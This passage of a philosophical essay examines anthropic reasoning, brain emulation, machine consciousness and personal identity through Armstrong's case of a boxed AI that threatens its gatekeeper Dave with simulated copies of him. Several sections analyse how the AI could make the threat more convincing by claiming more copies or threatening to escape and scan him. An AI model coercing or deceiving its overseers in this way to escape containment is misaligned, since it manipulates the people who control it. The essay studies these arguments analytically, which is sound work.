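Carlsmith also adapts a pair of cases from Stuart Armstrong, who later published the threat to Dave. In one, God creates ten people in the dark, one with a red jacket and nine with blue ones, and tosses a fair coin. An hour later he kills the nine in blue if it landed heads and the one in red if it landed tails. Under both SIA and SSA, a survivor should think it 10 percent likely that his jacket is red. In the other case, God never creates the people he would have killed. SIA still gives 10 percent, but SSA now gives 50 percent. It is hard to believe that whether the others were killed or never created should matter to someone who knows he is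 not one of them.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a story about cosmologists with two theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion. The evidence favours neither, and the cosmologists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely. In Carlsmith's continuation, the experiments favour the smaller universe, first by a thousand to one and then by a million to one, and the philosopher mortgages her house to keep betting on the larger one.

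Many people reject SIA because of this story. If Dave starts out 99.9 percent sure that the AI is bluffing and ends up 99.9 percent sure that he is a copy, he is reasoning just like the philosopher.

Carlsmith agrees that this is a bad result, but argues that SSA is no more modest. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that humanity will die out after 200 billion people have lived, and a 90 percent chance that it will die out after 200 trillion have. If your reference class is all humans, SSA multiplies the odds of early extinction by a thousand, because you are a thousand times as large a share of the class if humanity dies out early. Your credence in early extinction rises from 10 percent to about 99 percent. This is a version of the Doomsday argument. Under SIA, your credence stays at 10 percent, because the number of people with exactly your evidence is the same in both cases.

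Both rules can override scientific evidence, so Carlsmith compares their other consequences. Following SSA can mean being sure how a fair coin will land, or expecting a boulder to swerve, and he finds this worse than being too confident about cosmology, as SIA can require. SIA also needs no reference class. He therefore prefers SIA and thinks we should consider accepting what it implies about the philosopher, though he is not certain of either rule. Someone who gives SSA 10 percent credence might end up only 90 percent confident that the larger universe is the real one.

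SIA has an odd consequence of its own for people who might have copies. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room, only if the boulder swerves. Before you enter a white room yourself, SIA lets you expect the boulder to roll straight on. Once you are inside, you become almost certain that it swerved. You would change your mind in this way whatever the boulder did, and you could predict that in advance. Carlsmith admits that this result is not entirely innocuous. An AI could also use it to mislead people. If the AI convinced someone that it copies him only when a certain claim is true, he would come to believe the claim, even if it was false and there were no copies.

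### Can the AI win by naming a larger number?

Under SIA, the odds that Dave is a copy are pN to 1, where pN is the number of copies he initially expected. If the AI claims a billion copies instead of a million, and Dave finds this a thousand times harder to believe, p falls to 0.000001, but pN is still 1,000. If he finds it only a hundred times harder to believe, the odds rise to 10,000 to 1, so the less plausible threat is more effective. Carlsmith calls this an epistemic version of Pascal's mugging, because the number of people in a hypothesis can grow faster than our credence in it shrinks.

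Dave's credence must eventually fall as the claimed number of copies rises, because his credences in all the possible numbers can't add up to more than 1. But larger claims will still become more convincing unless his credence falls at least tenfold each time the AI adds a zero. If it only halves each time, the sum stays finite, but pN grows fivefold with each zero.

Dave has some reason to let it fall that fast. An honest AI can run only as many copies as its hardware allows, but a bluffing one can name any number, so a large enough number is a sign of a bluff. But what Dave knows about the hardware comes from the world he sees, and if he is a copy, the computer running him may be far larger than the one in front of him. He can hardly rule this out completely, and SIA multiplies whatever credence he has left.

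Another reply is to give each additional copy less weight than the one before. Carlsmith is not persuaded by this either. Thirders already favour tails because Beauty wakes up twice instead of once, and he sees no reason why this reasoning would fail for larger numbers. He regards the mugging as a real problem without a known solution, but he does not give up SIA, because expected-value reasoning about ordinary choices has a similar problem and is still too useful to abandon.

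SSA is less vulnerable. With the narrow reference class, the number of copies never makes the AI more believable. If the class also includes eight billion outsiders, more copies raise the share of people who read the message, but that share can't exceed 100 percent, so the copies can multiply the odds in the AI's favour by at most about eight billion. If Dave's starting credence is below one in eight billion, no number of copies will make him think he is probably one of them. But this limit depends on the size of the reference class, so it is as arbitrary as the choice of class.

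### Attempts to do without either rule

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, rejects both rules as general methods. He compares SIA to a standard correction in statistics. If a forest contains one pack of five wolves and another of ten, a wolf you glimpse at random is twice as likely to come from the larger pack. But suppose the forest contains only one pack, equally likely to have five or ten members, and a guide has promised to show you a wolf whatever the pack's size. You then learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing the wolf. Burock thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher wrongly applies the correction to a case of this second kind, because only one of the two universes is real and she was bound to find herself in it.

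The same argument would leave Dave's credence in the copies at 0.001, on the grounds that he would have read the message whether or not the AI was bluffing. This assumes that he is the original, because a copy would not have existed if the AI had been bluffing.

Burock also argues that if observers are truly indistinguishable, their number should not affect probabilities, just as a thousand marbles that nobody can tell apart would count as a single outcome. That seems too strong. If one of a thousand identical-looking marbles has a diamond inside, someone who picks a marble at random still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the diamond.

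*Against Self-Location* allows that there may be a right way to divide credence between possible worlds, but denies that there is a right way to divide it between people in the same world who can't tell which of them they are. It favours the "double halfer" answer to Sleeping Beauty, in which her credence in heads is one half when she wakes up and stays the same after she learns that it is Monday. On this view, Dave would keep his credence of 0.001 that the copies exist and could divide it however he liked between being the original and being a copy, so his credence that he is a copy could be anything from 0 to 0.001.

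The paper's argument for this freedom starts with a betting example. Five copies of a person are about to wake up with the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The higher a copy's number, the more food she has received and the heavier she is. Each must bet on her own number without knowing it. If they want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they care about one another in proportion to body mass, they should all bet on 10. The paper concludes that in such cases a credence is only a measure of how much one cares about each person, and that rationality does not determine what one should care about.

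This works better for betting than for belief. Dave may want to know where he is without planning to bet for anyone. Similarly, Carlsmith says that when he wonders about copies of himself, he is asking what is true. Armstrong has proposed choosing a policy without settling such credences, but Carlsmith points out that this seems to leave the question of belief unanswered.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, look for a middle way. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking such a person at random from the whole population. In a larger universe, such a person is more likely to exist but less likely to be picked. As long as exact matches are very rare, the two effects cancel out, and the philosopher has no reason to prefer the larger universe.

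In Dave's case, however, this method seems to give nearly the same answer as SIA. Someone with Dave's memories exists whether or not the AI copies him, but copying him multiplies the share of people who have those memories by almost a million. The extra observers in the larger universe mostly lead lives unlike ours, whereas all the extra observers in the AI's computer have Dave's memories.

Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough. This is true in Dave's case for very large classes, since eight trillion outsiders would give almost the same answer as eight billion. But a class with only 999 outsiders gives an answer of 0.5, so Dave would need some way to know that this class is too small.

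They also discuss an earlier rule by the statistician Radford Neal, which takes into account only whether someone with one's memories exists *somewhere*. Since someone with Dave's memories exists whether or not the AI is bluffing, this rule leaves his credence that the copies exist at 0.001. Carlsmith objects that someone who follows the rule also learns nothing from the red jacket if the ten people are otherwise exact duplicates.

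### The effect on Bostrom's argument

Both rules support Bostrom's step from the fraction of people who are simulated to one's own credence that one is simulated, at least if those people share one's evidence. But they give different probabilities that the fraction is high.

In Thomas's example, there is a 10 percent chance of 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one and a 90 percent chance of no simulated people. We assume the number of unsimulated people is the same either way. If the reference class contains only people with experiences like ours, SSA leaves the 10 percent chance unchanged and gives a credence of about 9.9 percent that one is simulated. SIA gives about 90.9 percent. These are the figures that Thomas's argument and Carlsmith's alternative produced, so their disagreement about where to start has the same effect as a choice between SSA and SIA.

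Under this form of SSA, Bostrom's conclusion keeps its three parts. Someone who thinks civilisations nearly always die out early, or nearly always lose interest in ancestor-simulations, can still believe they are probably not simulated. Under SIA this is much harder, because the worlds in which those things happen contain few people like us. Even a credence of one in a million that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that you are simulated. Anyone who thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher is unreasonable should be equally suspicious of this result.

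With a wider reference class, the result under SSA depends on whom the class includes. If it adds a vast number of outsiders, and that number is the same whether or not the copies exist, SSA again approaches SIA. But if it includes posthumans, SSA makes a world crowded with posthumans less likely, because experiences like ours would be rare there. Bostrom expects such posthuman civilisations to run the simulations.

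Carlsmith does not conclude from SIA that we are simulated. SIA favours even stranger possibilities, such as a civilisation that does nothing but simulate your present experience over and over. Taken to its limit, SIA also makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many people with your evidence, and it then gives no definite answer about which infinite universe you are in. SSA has trouble with infinite universes too, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

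*Against Self-Location* argues that Bostrom's conclusion would be too strong even if we knew that most people with our experiences were simulated. According to the paper, his supporters should say only that people who care equally about everyone with exactly their own experiences should have a high credence that they are simulated.

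## Could a computer hold a conscious copy of a particular person?

Dave started with a credence of 0.001 that the AI had really copied him. Whether that is too high or too low depends on what copying a person would involve. The AI would have to learn what distinguishes his mind from everyone else's and reproduce it in a computer. Even then, the copy would give him reason to be less sure who he is only if it had experiences, and many philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that it would.

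### Imitating a person

A program could produce Dave's replies by learning the patterns in what he says and continuing them, or by reproducing the processes in his brain that make him say it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the first kind of program a simulation and the second an emulation. Bostrom and other philosophers use "simulation" more broadly, so "imitation" is a clearer name for the first kind.

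Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent a memory. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

Language models already imitate individuals fairly well. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,052 American adults. Its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave the model some of this material, told it to imitate the person, and asked it questions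 from the General Social Survey, a widely used American questionnaire, without showing it the person's own answers to those questions. Because people do not always give the same answers twice, the participants answered the questions again two weeks later.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and gender | 60.4% |
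| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

On a scale from 0 for always giving the most common answer to 1 for matching people as well as they match themselves, the best of these imitations scored about two-thirds. Removing a random 80 percent of each interview reduced the accuracy of imitations based on the interview alone only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A long conversation with Dave could therefore give the AI a fair idea of his opinions. It might learn less about what he will do when something is at stake, because in the economic games the imitations did no better than the group average.

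A model can do all this without containing anything like the participant's brain. The interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. Similarly, if the AI shows Dave messages that seem to come from his copies, written in his own style and begging him to open the box, it could have written them without running any copies.

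### How far brain emulation has come

To emulate a brain, researchers first need a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, they chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices through an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one to the next.

In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), two members of the project, describe the map in *A connectomics milestone* as the largest brain map to date, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and say that mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is not yet possible. The table combines their account with the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

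| Animal | Wiring that researchers have mapped | Models that they have run |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), 300 neurons | All of it, in several individuals | Worms that crawl and respond to simple cues |
| Fruit fly | All of it, in both sexes | Simplified whole-brain models that reproduce some circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way | Mostly single circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
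| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
| Human | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very simplified networks of nearly human size |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, so the large networks in the last row do not reproduce anybody's wiring.

Even a complete wiring map leaves out much of what a model needs. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. In the worm, researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took paths that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside their connections. Nobody has yet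 recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and in the worm researchers have recorded about half. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware, the subject of Bostrom's estimates.

Early in 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video in which a virtual fly finds its way to food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result, in which the team connected an existing brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. More than a thousand neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the team used a handful of them for high-level commands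 such as direction and speed. Separate controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and the brain model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a model works as a fly's brain does. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes a virtual fly that behaved in a very similar way without any connectome. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team got a virtual fly to walk by attaching a model of a worm's nervous system to its body and training another network to turn the worm model's signals into leg movements. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that his company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". After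 the release of the male fly's connectome in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

If Dave's surroundings are real and the year is 2026, he has excellent reasons to think that nobody can emulate him. No one has mapped a human brain, and the only known way to map one in enough detail would have destroyed his. These reasons give him less assurance about an AI that may be far better at neuroscience than any human, and less still if he is living through a replay in some later year.

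### Copying someone from a conversation

Another problem for Armstrong's AI is that its only information about Dave is what he has typed. The interviews that Park and colleagues collected averaged 6,491 words, or roughly 40,000 characters. Even at one character per connection between neurons, describing the connections in the male fly's map would take about three thousand times as many characters. The AI could save effort by starting from a typical human brain and working out only how Dave's differs. But general knowledge of brains will not reveal the name of a childhood friend he has never mentioned.

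Guessing doesn't help much either. If the AI lacks only 100 independent yes-or-no facts about Dave's past, there are about 10^30 ways to fill them in, and a million copies with different guesses will almost certainly all be wrong. The AI could instead threaten to escape one day, scan his brain and replay this conversation. To replay it exactly, it would have to work out from the later scan what Dave's brain was like during the conversation.

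A better reply to the objection is that the copies may not have to be accurate. Suppose the AI doesn't know the colour of Dave's first bicycle, so it gives different copies memories of different colours. A copy who remembers a green bicycle cannot check this against the original's memories. He may be a poor likeness of Dave and still be convinced that he is Dave. Chalmers similarly thinks that the simulation hypothesis in general requires only humanlike minds, not perfect simulations of any existing human being.

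Rough copies need a different argument, because Elga's principle covers only people who cannot tell their states apart from within, and remembering a green bicycle is a different state from remembering a red one. Dave has to compare how likely his memories would be if he were the original with how likely they would be if he were a copy. If one child in ten has a green first bicycle, and the AI gives green ones to a tenth of the copies, his memory of a green bicycle is not evidence either way. But if the AI's inventions are vaguer and less coherent than real lives, a rich and consistent set of memories is evidence that he is the original, unless the AI has also made the copies bad at noticing gaps. Carlsmith made the same kind of comparison between possible worlds with his unborn soul, and this argument has the same weaknesses.

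### Minds that nobody could copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a deeper obstacle to copying a person. In quantum physics, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Such states might affect whether a neuron fires, for instance through microscopic noise in the channels that let sodium ions into the cell. If a person's experience depends on these states, no scan could produce an exact copy of that person.

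Aaronson came to this idea through puzzles about what it would be like to be a program. A computer could run Dave's program backwards, or at one step every thousand years, or in an encrypted form that nobody could recognise without a key kept far away. Somebody could also work through it with pen and paper. Aaronson says he has no idea what, if anything, Dave would experience in these cases. He wonders whether they count against the view that programs have experiences like ours. If programs don't have such experiences, Dave can leave them out when he asks which person he might be.

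Aaronson offers this as a possibility to explore, and nobody has shown that experience depends on states of this kind. Chalmers points out that brains have to work despite constant noise, so a simulation could behave like a human being if it reproduced the general pattern of the noise. But Aaronson's suggestion is about experience, so a program that behaved like a human being would not refute it.

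A more awkward consequence is that a simulated Aaronson would be troubled by the same puzzles as the real one and might take the same comfort in thinking that nobody could copy him, but he would be wrong. Aaronson agrees that we cannot find out by introspection whether we can be copied. He replies that a character in a novel could also say everything he says, and that assuming the character or the program experiences anything begs the question.

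### The case for conscious simulations

Chalmers defends substrate independence with an argument about gradual replacement. Suppose that surgeons replace all of Dave's neurons, one by one, with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. He therefore behaves as before and still says that his coffee smells wonderful. If chips cannot support consciousness, his experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

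Dave's conscious experience might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between a full inner life and none. Or it might have faded gradually. Halfway through the operation, Dave would then have had only a trace of the smell left while sincerely insisting, with his reasoning intact, that it was as strong as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the experience would probably survive. A computer simulation can contain the same pattern of interactions as the chips, so he thinks it can probably be conscious too.

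Godfrey-Smith denies that Dave would behave exactly as before. Any chip will differ a little from the neuron it replaces, perhaps by a fraction of a millisecond. This will affect when other neurons fire and eventually how Dave moves his hand. An experience that lasts a millisecond longer is also a slightly different experience, even if nobody could notice. As the replacements add up, Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to expect experience to stay the same, and thinks it could change "first a little, then a lot". Chalmers replies that his argument requires only that Dave keep behaving like a human being and not announce that his experiences are fading.

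The philosopher John Searle imagined a more disturbing outcome, in which the patient finds that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up, because the patient's horror would have to occur without the brain activity that normally goes with horror. Still, it shows why the operation might not settle the question. Chalmers suspects that replacing brain tissue with chips may become possible in the coming decades and will then provide evidence. But if patients report that nothing has changed, someone who agrees with Searle can answer that the chips would make them say so anyway.

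### The case against

Searle is better known for the Chinese room argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he answers written questions so well that people outside think he knows Chinese, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as Dave understands English although none of his neurons does.

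Searle also remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated pocket calculator really adds, so the rainstorm is a good comparison only for someone who already thinks that consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, supports a different objection. It identifies consciousness with how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A computer's consciousness therefore depends on its hardware, whichever program it runs. In an ordinary computer, each component directly affects only a few others, so defenders of the theory say that even a perfect simulation of Dave's brain would have hardly any consciousness. The theory allows a machine to be conscious if its circuits physically affect one another as neurons do, so an AI with suitable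 hardware could still make conscious copies. Aaronson has also criticised the theory itself, arguing that it makes a large enough grid of simple logic gates more conscious than a human being, even if the grid does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence, but critics see it as a reason to reject the theory.

Godfrey-Smith bases his own doubts on what brains physically do. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical spikes, but slower oscillations also sweep across large parts of the brain. He draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies, and thinks each kind of activity affects the other. The oscillations make a neuron more or less ready to fire, and a small shift in timing can change which group of neurons it fires with. A computer could store a number for the voltage at each point in the brain and keep updating it. Godfrey-Smith thinks this would only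 represent the oscillations, and that consciousness requires something that actually has them or a close physical equivalent.

Chalmers answers that updating the numbers is a physical process too. Parts of the computer really affect other parts, in patterns that match those in the brain at some level of abstraction. He and Godfrey-Smith disagree about which level matters for consciousness. Godfrey-Smith says he can show that the usual reasons for believing in substrate independence are weak, but not that it is false. Chalmers regards biological views like Godfrey-Smith's as serious possibilities.

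The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently argued that consciousness is more closely connected to life than to computation. On his view, brains exist mainly to regulate the body's internal condition, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and our most basic feelings arise from this regulation. He adds that neurons have to keep themselves alive, so we cannot separate what a brain does from what it is made of the way we can separate software from hardware. A simulated body has no real metabolism to maintain. Seth therefore considers conscious computers unlikely, but does not rule them out.

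Chalmers argues against Godfrey-Smith that a process can be the basis of consciousness in humans without being necessary for it in every system. The same point applies to Seth. A simulated Dave could have a simulated body and regulate its simulated temperature. If that is not enough for consciousness, some feature of living cells must make the difference, and nobody has yet established which one.

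### If simulated minds might feel nothing

These arguments leave room for doubt on both sides, so Dave may want to divide his credence. Suppose he knows that the AI is running a million exact simulations of him, but has a credence of only 0.3 that they are conscious. He is certain that he himself is conscious, so he must be the original if the simulations aren't. If they are conscious, he is one of 1,000,001 people with the same experiences.

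Under SSA with the narrow reference class, which here contains only conscious people in exactly his situation, the number of copies doesn't affect the 0.3. His credence that he is a copy is therefore

Cr(copy) = 0.3 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.3

If a person gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a computer could hold a conscious copy of him, his probability of being such a copy cannot rise above 0.3, however many copies the AI runs. If he also gives only 0.001 to the claim that the AI is running them, his probability of being a copy falls to about 0.0003.

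SIA removes this ceiling. It multiplies the 0.3 by 1,000,001 and leaves the other 0.7 as it is, because in that case only one conscious person is in his situation. If he knows that the simulations are running, then

Cr(copy) = 300,000 / 300,001 ≈ 0.999997

Even if he starts with a credence of 0.001 that the programs are running, he ends up at 300/301, or about 0.997. In the version where he knows they are running, he also becomes almost certain that computers can be conscious, merely because the AI is running so many programs. Like the Presumptuous Philosopher, he would be settling a dispute by reasoning alone, here between Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith.

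A person who is certain of being conscious can rule out being a copy that feels nothing, but not being a copy whose experience is dimmed or distorted by running on a computer. Such a copy would still be conscious and would have no undimmed experience to compare with its own. Even if Dave doubts that a computer could reproduce his experience exactly, he may therefore need to worry about copies whose experience differs somewhat from the original's.

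One could also object to Dave using his certainty in this way. Even if the copies were unconscious, each would produce the same sentence, "I am certain that I am conscious, so if simulations feel nothing, I am not a simulation," and each would be wrong. An onlooker who saw this sentence on 1,000,001 screens could not tell on which screen it was true. Dave seems to be repeating Dr. Evil's mistake of trusting memories that his duplicate also has.

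But Dave has more evidence than the onlooker. Elga's principle applies to Dr. Evil and his duplicate because their experiences are just alike. If simulations feel nothing, things do not seem any way to a copy, so it is not in a state that Dave could mistake for his own. Even internalists, who think that evidence consists of how things seem, can therefore say that Dave has evidence that the copies lack.

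The objection is stronger as a question about how Dave knows that he is conscious. The brain processes that make him say he is conscious also occur, in simulated form, in every copy. If these processes would produce the same words without any experience, it is puzzling how they could give him knowledge that he has experience. Some philosophers answer that he knows about his experience by having it, without inferring it from anything in his brain. Others find this mysterious and conclude that anything matching all of Dave's mental processes would be conscious. If they are right, the figure of 0.3 was far too low, and Dave loses most of the protection that his doubts about consciousness gave him.

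## Is the copy the same person as the original?

Suppose that computers can hold conscious copies of people. At noon, a scanner records the complete state of Ruth's brain without harming her, and she gets up and goes to lunch. At the same moment, a computer in another building starts to run the recording, and a woman with all of Ruth's memories wakes up in a simulated scanner. The copy will have a bad toothache all afternoon unless Ruth pays the technicians £500 before the scan.

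It helps to imagine that Ruth is entirely selfish, because a kind person might pay to spare anybody a toothache. In *Personal Identity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Olson uses a similar test with a brain transplant in place of the scan. He separates the question of whether some future person will be you from whether you have a selfish reason to care what happens to that person. Philosophers disagree about whether the two questions always have the same answer.

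### Exactly alike, or one and the same

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two copies of this morning's newspaper are qualitatively but not numerically identical. Ruth is numerically identical to the baby she once was, though she is hardly like that baby now.

At noon, the copy's mind is exactly like Ruth's, but it doesn't follow that they are one person. If Ruth were both the woman in the canteen and the woman in the simulation, those two women would be one woman. But at half past twelve, one is enjoying her soup and the other has a toothache, so they are clearly two people by then.

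### Continuity of mind

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century think that people persist through some continuity of mind. Memory alone is not enough. An old woman may remember her career as a lawyer, and the lawyer may have remembered paying a library fine as a student, but the old woman has forgotten the fine. If being the same person as someone in the past meant remembering that person's experiences, the old woman would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the student, but the old woman would not be the student, which is a contradiction.

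Modern versions therefore count mental causes of every kind. A later person is psychologically connected to Ruth if her state of mind results largely from Ruth's, and psychologically continuous with Ruth if a chain of such connections links them. The copy seems to qualify, because her beliefs and memories come from Ruth's through the recording. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right sort of cause. Sydney Shoemaker thinks that a person could survive the transfer of her brain's state to another brain, but Peter Unger disagrees. If Unger is right, only the woman in the canteen continues Ruth's life, and a selfish Ruth should keep her money.

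If Shoemaker is right, both women are continuous with Ruth, but she can't be both of them. The usual solution is a no-branching clause, which allows a later person to be Ruth only if she is the only person at that time who is continuous with Ruth. Neither woman meets that condition. Philosophers call the division of one person into two fission. On the standard psychological view, according to *Delayed Fission and Personal Identity* (2013), the original person ceases to exist and two others replace her. On this view, the scan at noon ended Ruth's existence even though it did not injure her, and the woman eating soup has existed for only half an hour.

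This is hard to believe, because it means that Ruth's survival depended on a computer that had no effect on her body or brain. If the computer had crashed at noon, the woman in the canteen would have been Ruth.

As worded, the clause also leads to a contradiction. Suppose the technicians start the copy at three o'clock and delete it at four. At half past three, two people are continuous with Ruth, so the woman who went to the canteen, now back at her desk, is not Ruth. At five she is again the only person continuous with Ruth, so she is Ruth. But she is also the only person continuous with the woman at the desk at half past three, so she is that woman too, even though that woman was not Ruth.

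A defender of the clause has to rewrite it to avoid this contradiction. Gustafsson argues in *Non-branching personal persistence* (2018) that an account of personal persistence needs such a clause if it takes persistence to consist in a continuity that can branch. He finds earlier versions inadequate and proposes a new one.

Under the no-branching clause, neither the copy nor the woman in the canteen will be Ruth. If selfish concern follows identity, Ruth therefore has no selfish reason to pay for the copy's comfort, but she also has no selfish reason to care whether the soup is poisoned.

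### Does it matter who survives?

Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this one that identity is not what matters in survival. If the computer crashes, Ruth goes to lunch and has everything that a person ordinarily wants from staying alive. If it works, the woman at lunch has the same body, memories and plans as she would have had after a crash. Ruth therefore still gets whatever she had reason to want, although under the no-branching clause she no longer exists. Parfit thought that we have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with us, and that this usually happens because we go on existing.

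On this view, as long as the recording is an acceptable kind of cause, Ruth has much the same reason to pay the £500 as she would have to book herself a dentist's appointment. She doesn't have to decide whether the copy will be her.

Her reason lasts only until noon. The copy's state of mind at one o'clock depends on Ruth's at noon, but not on anything that the woman in the canteen thinks at half past twelve. If the technicians come to her table and ask for the money then, a selfish woman can refuse. (Parfit's followers do have to insist that the chains of connection run forwards in time. A chain that could run back to noon and then forward again would link her to the copy after all.)

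Some philosophers disagree with Parfit and hold that identity does matter. They can say that I have a special reason to look after my own future simply because it is mine. This is plausible in everyday life, but anyone who combines it with the no-branching clause has to accept that Ruth should dread the scan as she would death.

### Two people in one scanner

David Lewis, who devised the example of the two gods on their mountains, tried to keep both the idea that identity matters and the idea that continuity matters. He thought that a person extends through time as a road extends through space, and is made up of short-lived parts called stages. Two people can share stages and then separate, as two roads can share a stretch and then fork. On this view, two people shared all of Ruth's stages until noon, and then one went to the canteen while the other went on in the simulation. Lewis can therefore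 say that nobody died and that nobody is identical with two people.

It sounds absurd to say that two people ate Ruth's breakfast. *Survival and Identity*, a set of lecture notes on Lewis, explains that this sounds less absurd if two people count as identical at any time when they share a stage. On this way of counting, there is one person in the scanner at eleven and there are two people at one o'clock.

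Parfit objected that Lewis had not preserved the ordinary wish to survive. Suppose the woman in the canteen chokes at one o'clock and dies. Before noon she wanted to live, and it seems no comfort to her that another person, with whom she once shared some stages, is still alive.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that the original could not have had a wish for herself alone. Before the copying at noon, a single stage does the thinking for both people, so the closest they can come to an ordinary wish to survive is "let us survive". This could mean "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Lewis thinks it mainly means the first, because the second would go unfulfilled even for the copy, who plainly does have what she wanted.

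He illustrates the point with an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records a customer's mind from time to time, and if the customer dies in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Someone who finds this fairly satisfactory, or who objects only to the new body, has the weaker wish. Lewis thinks everyone else has it too, since a person who is about to divide without knowing it has the same desires as the rest of us.

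Lewis was writing about survival, but his reasoning seems to cover the toothache too. If the occupant of the scanner dreads an afternoon of pain, the dread belongs to both people, and one of them will have the pain, so they have a selfish reason to pay. A drawback of the theory is that the number of people in the scanner at eleven depends on what the technicians do later. If they run a million copies, 1,000,001 people already shared Ruth's body at breakfast. Philosophers also disagree about whether people have stages at all.

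### Closest continuers and living animals

On Robert Nozick's account in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), a later person is Ruth if she continues Ruth's life more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. If two candidates tie, neither is Ruth. The woman in the canteen has Ruth's mind and body, while the copy has only her mind, so the woman in the canteen is Ruth. Ruth therefore has no selfish reason to pay, at least if she is selfishly concerned only for the person she will be.

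But if Ruth had died in the scanner, the copy might have been her closest continuer, and so might have been Ruth. Whether the copy is Ruth therefore depends on what happens to somebody else. Nozick accepted this, but critics find it almost as odd as the results of the no-branching clause.

On the biological view, which Olson defends, we are organisms, and each of us goes wherever the organism goes. The scanner took nothing out of Ruth's body but information, so Ruth is in the canteen. No human organism exists inside the computer. The copy would not be Ruth even if the original had died, and a selfish Ruth has no more reason to pay for her than for a stranger. (Someone could accept the biological view and still agree with Parfit that identity isn't what matters, in which case Ruth might have a reason to pay after all.)

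The main argument for this view starts from the organism in the scanner, which had a healthy human brain and so seems to have been able to think. If Ruth is something other than this organism, then two beings were having each of her thoughts, and it is hard to see how she could know which of them she was. The usual objection is that if surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another body, most people would expect her to go with it, but on the biological view she stays behind with an empty head. Olson reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that defenders of the view generally admit this is awkward but think the arguments on their side outweigh it.

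### What philosophers believe

If the scan had killed Ruth, every theory of identity described above except the biological one could allow the copy to be her. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, included two questions of this type, in which no original remains. A teletransporter makes a new body out of new matter, and mind uploading replaces the brain with a digital emulation. The figures come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*:

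| Case | Survival | Death | Other | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.24% | 40.06% | 25.52% | 1,575 |
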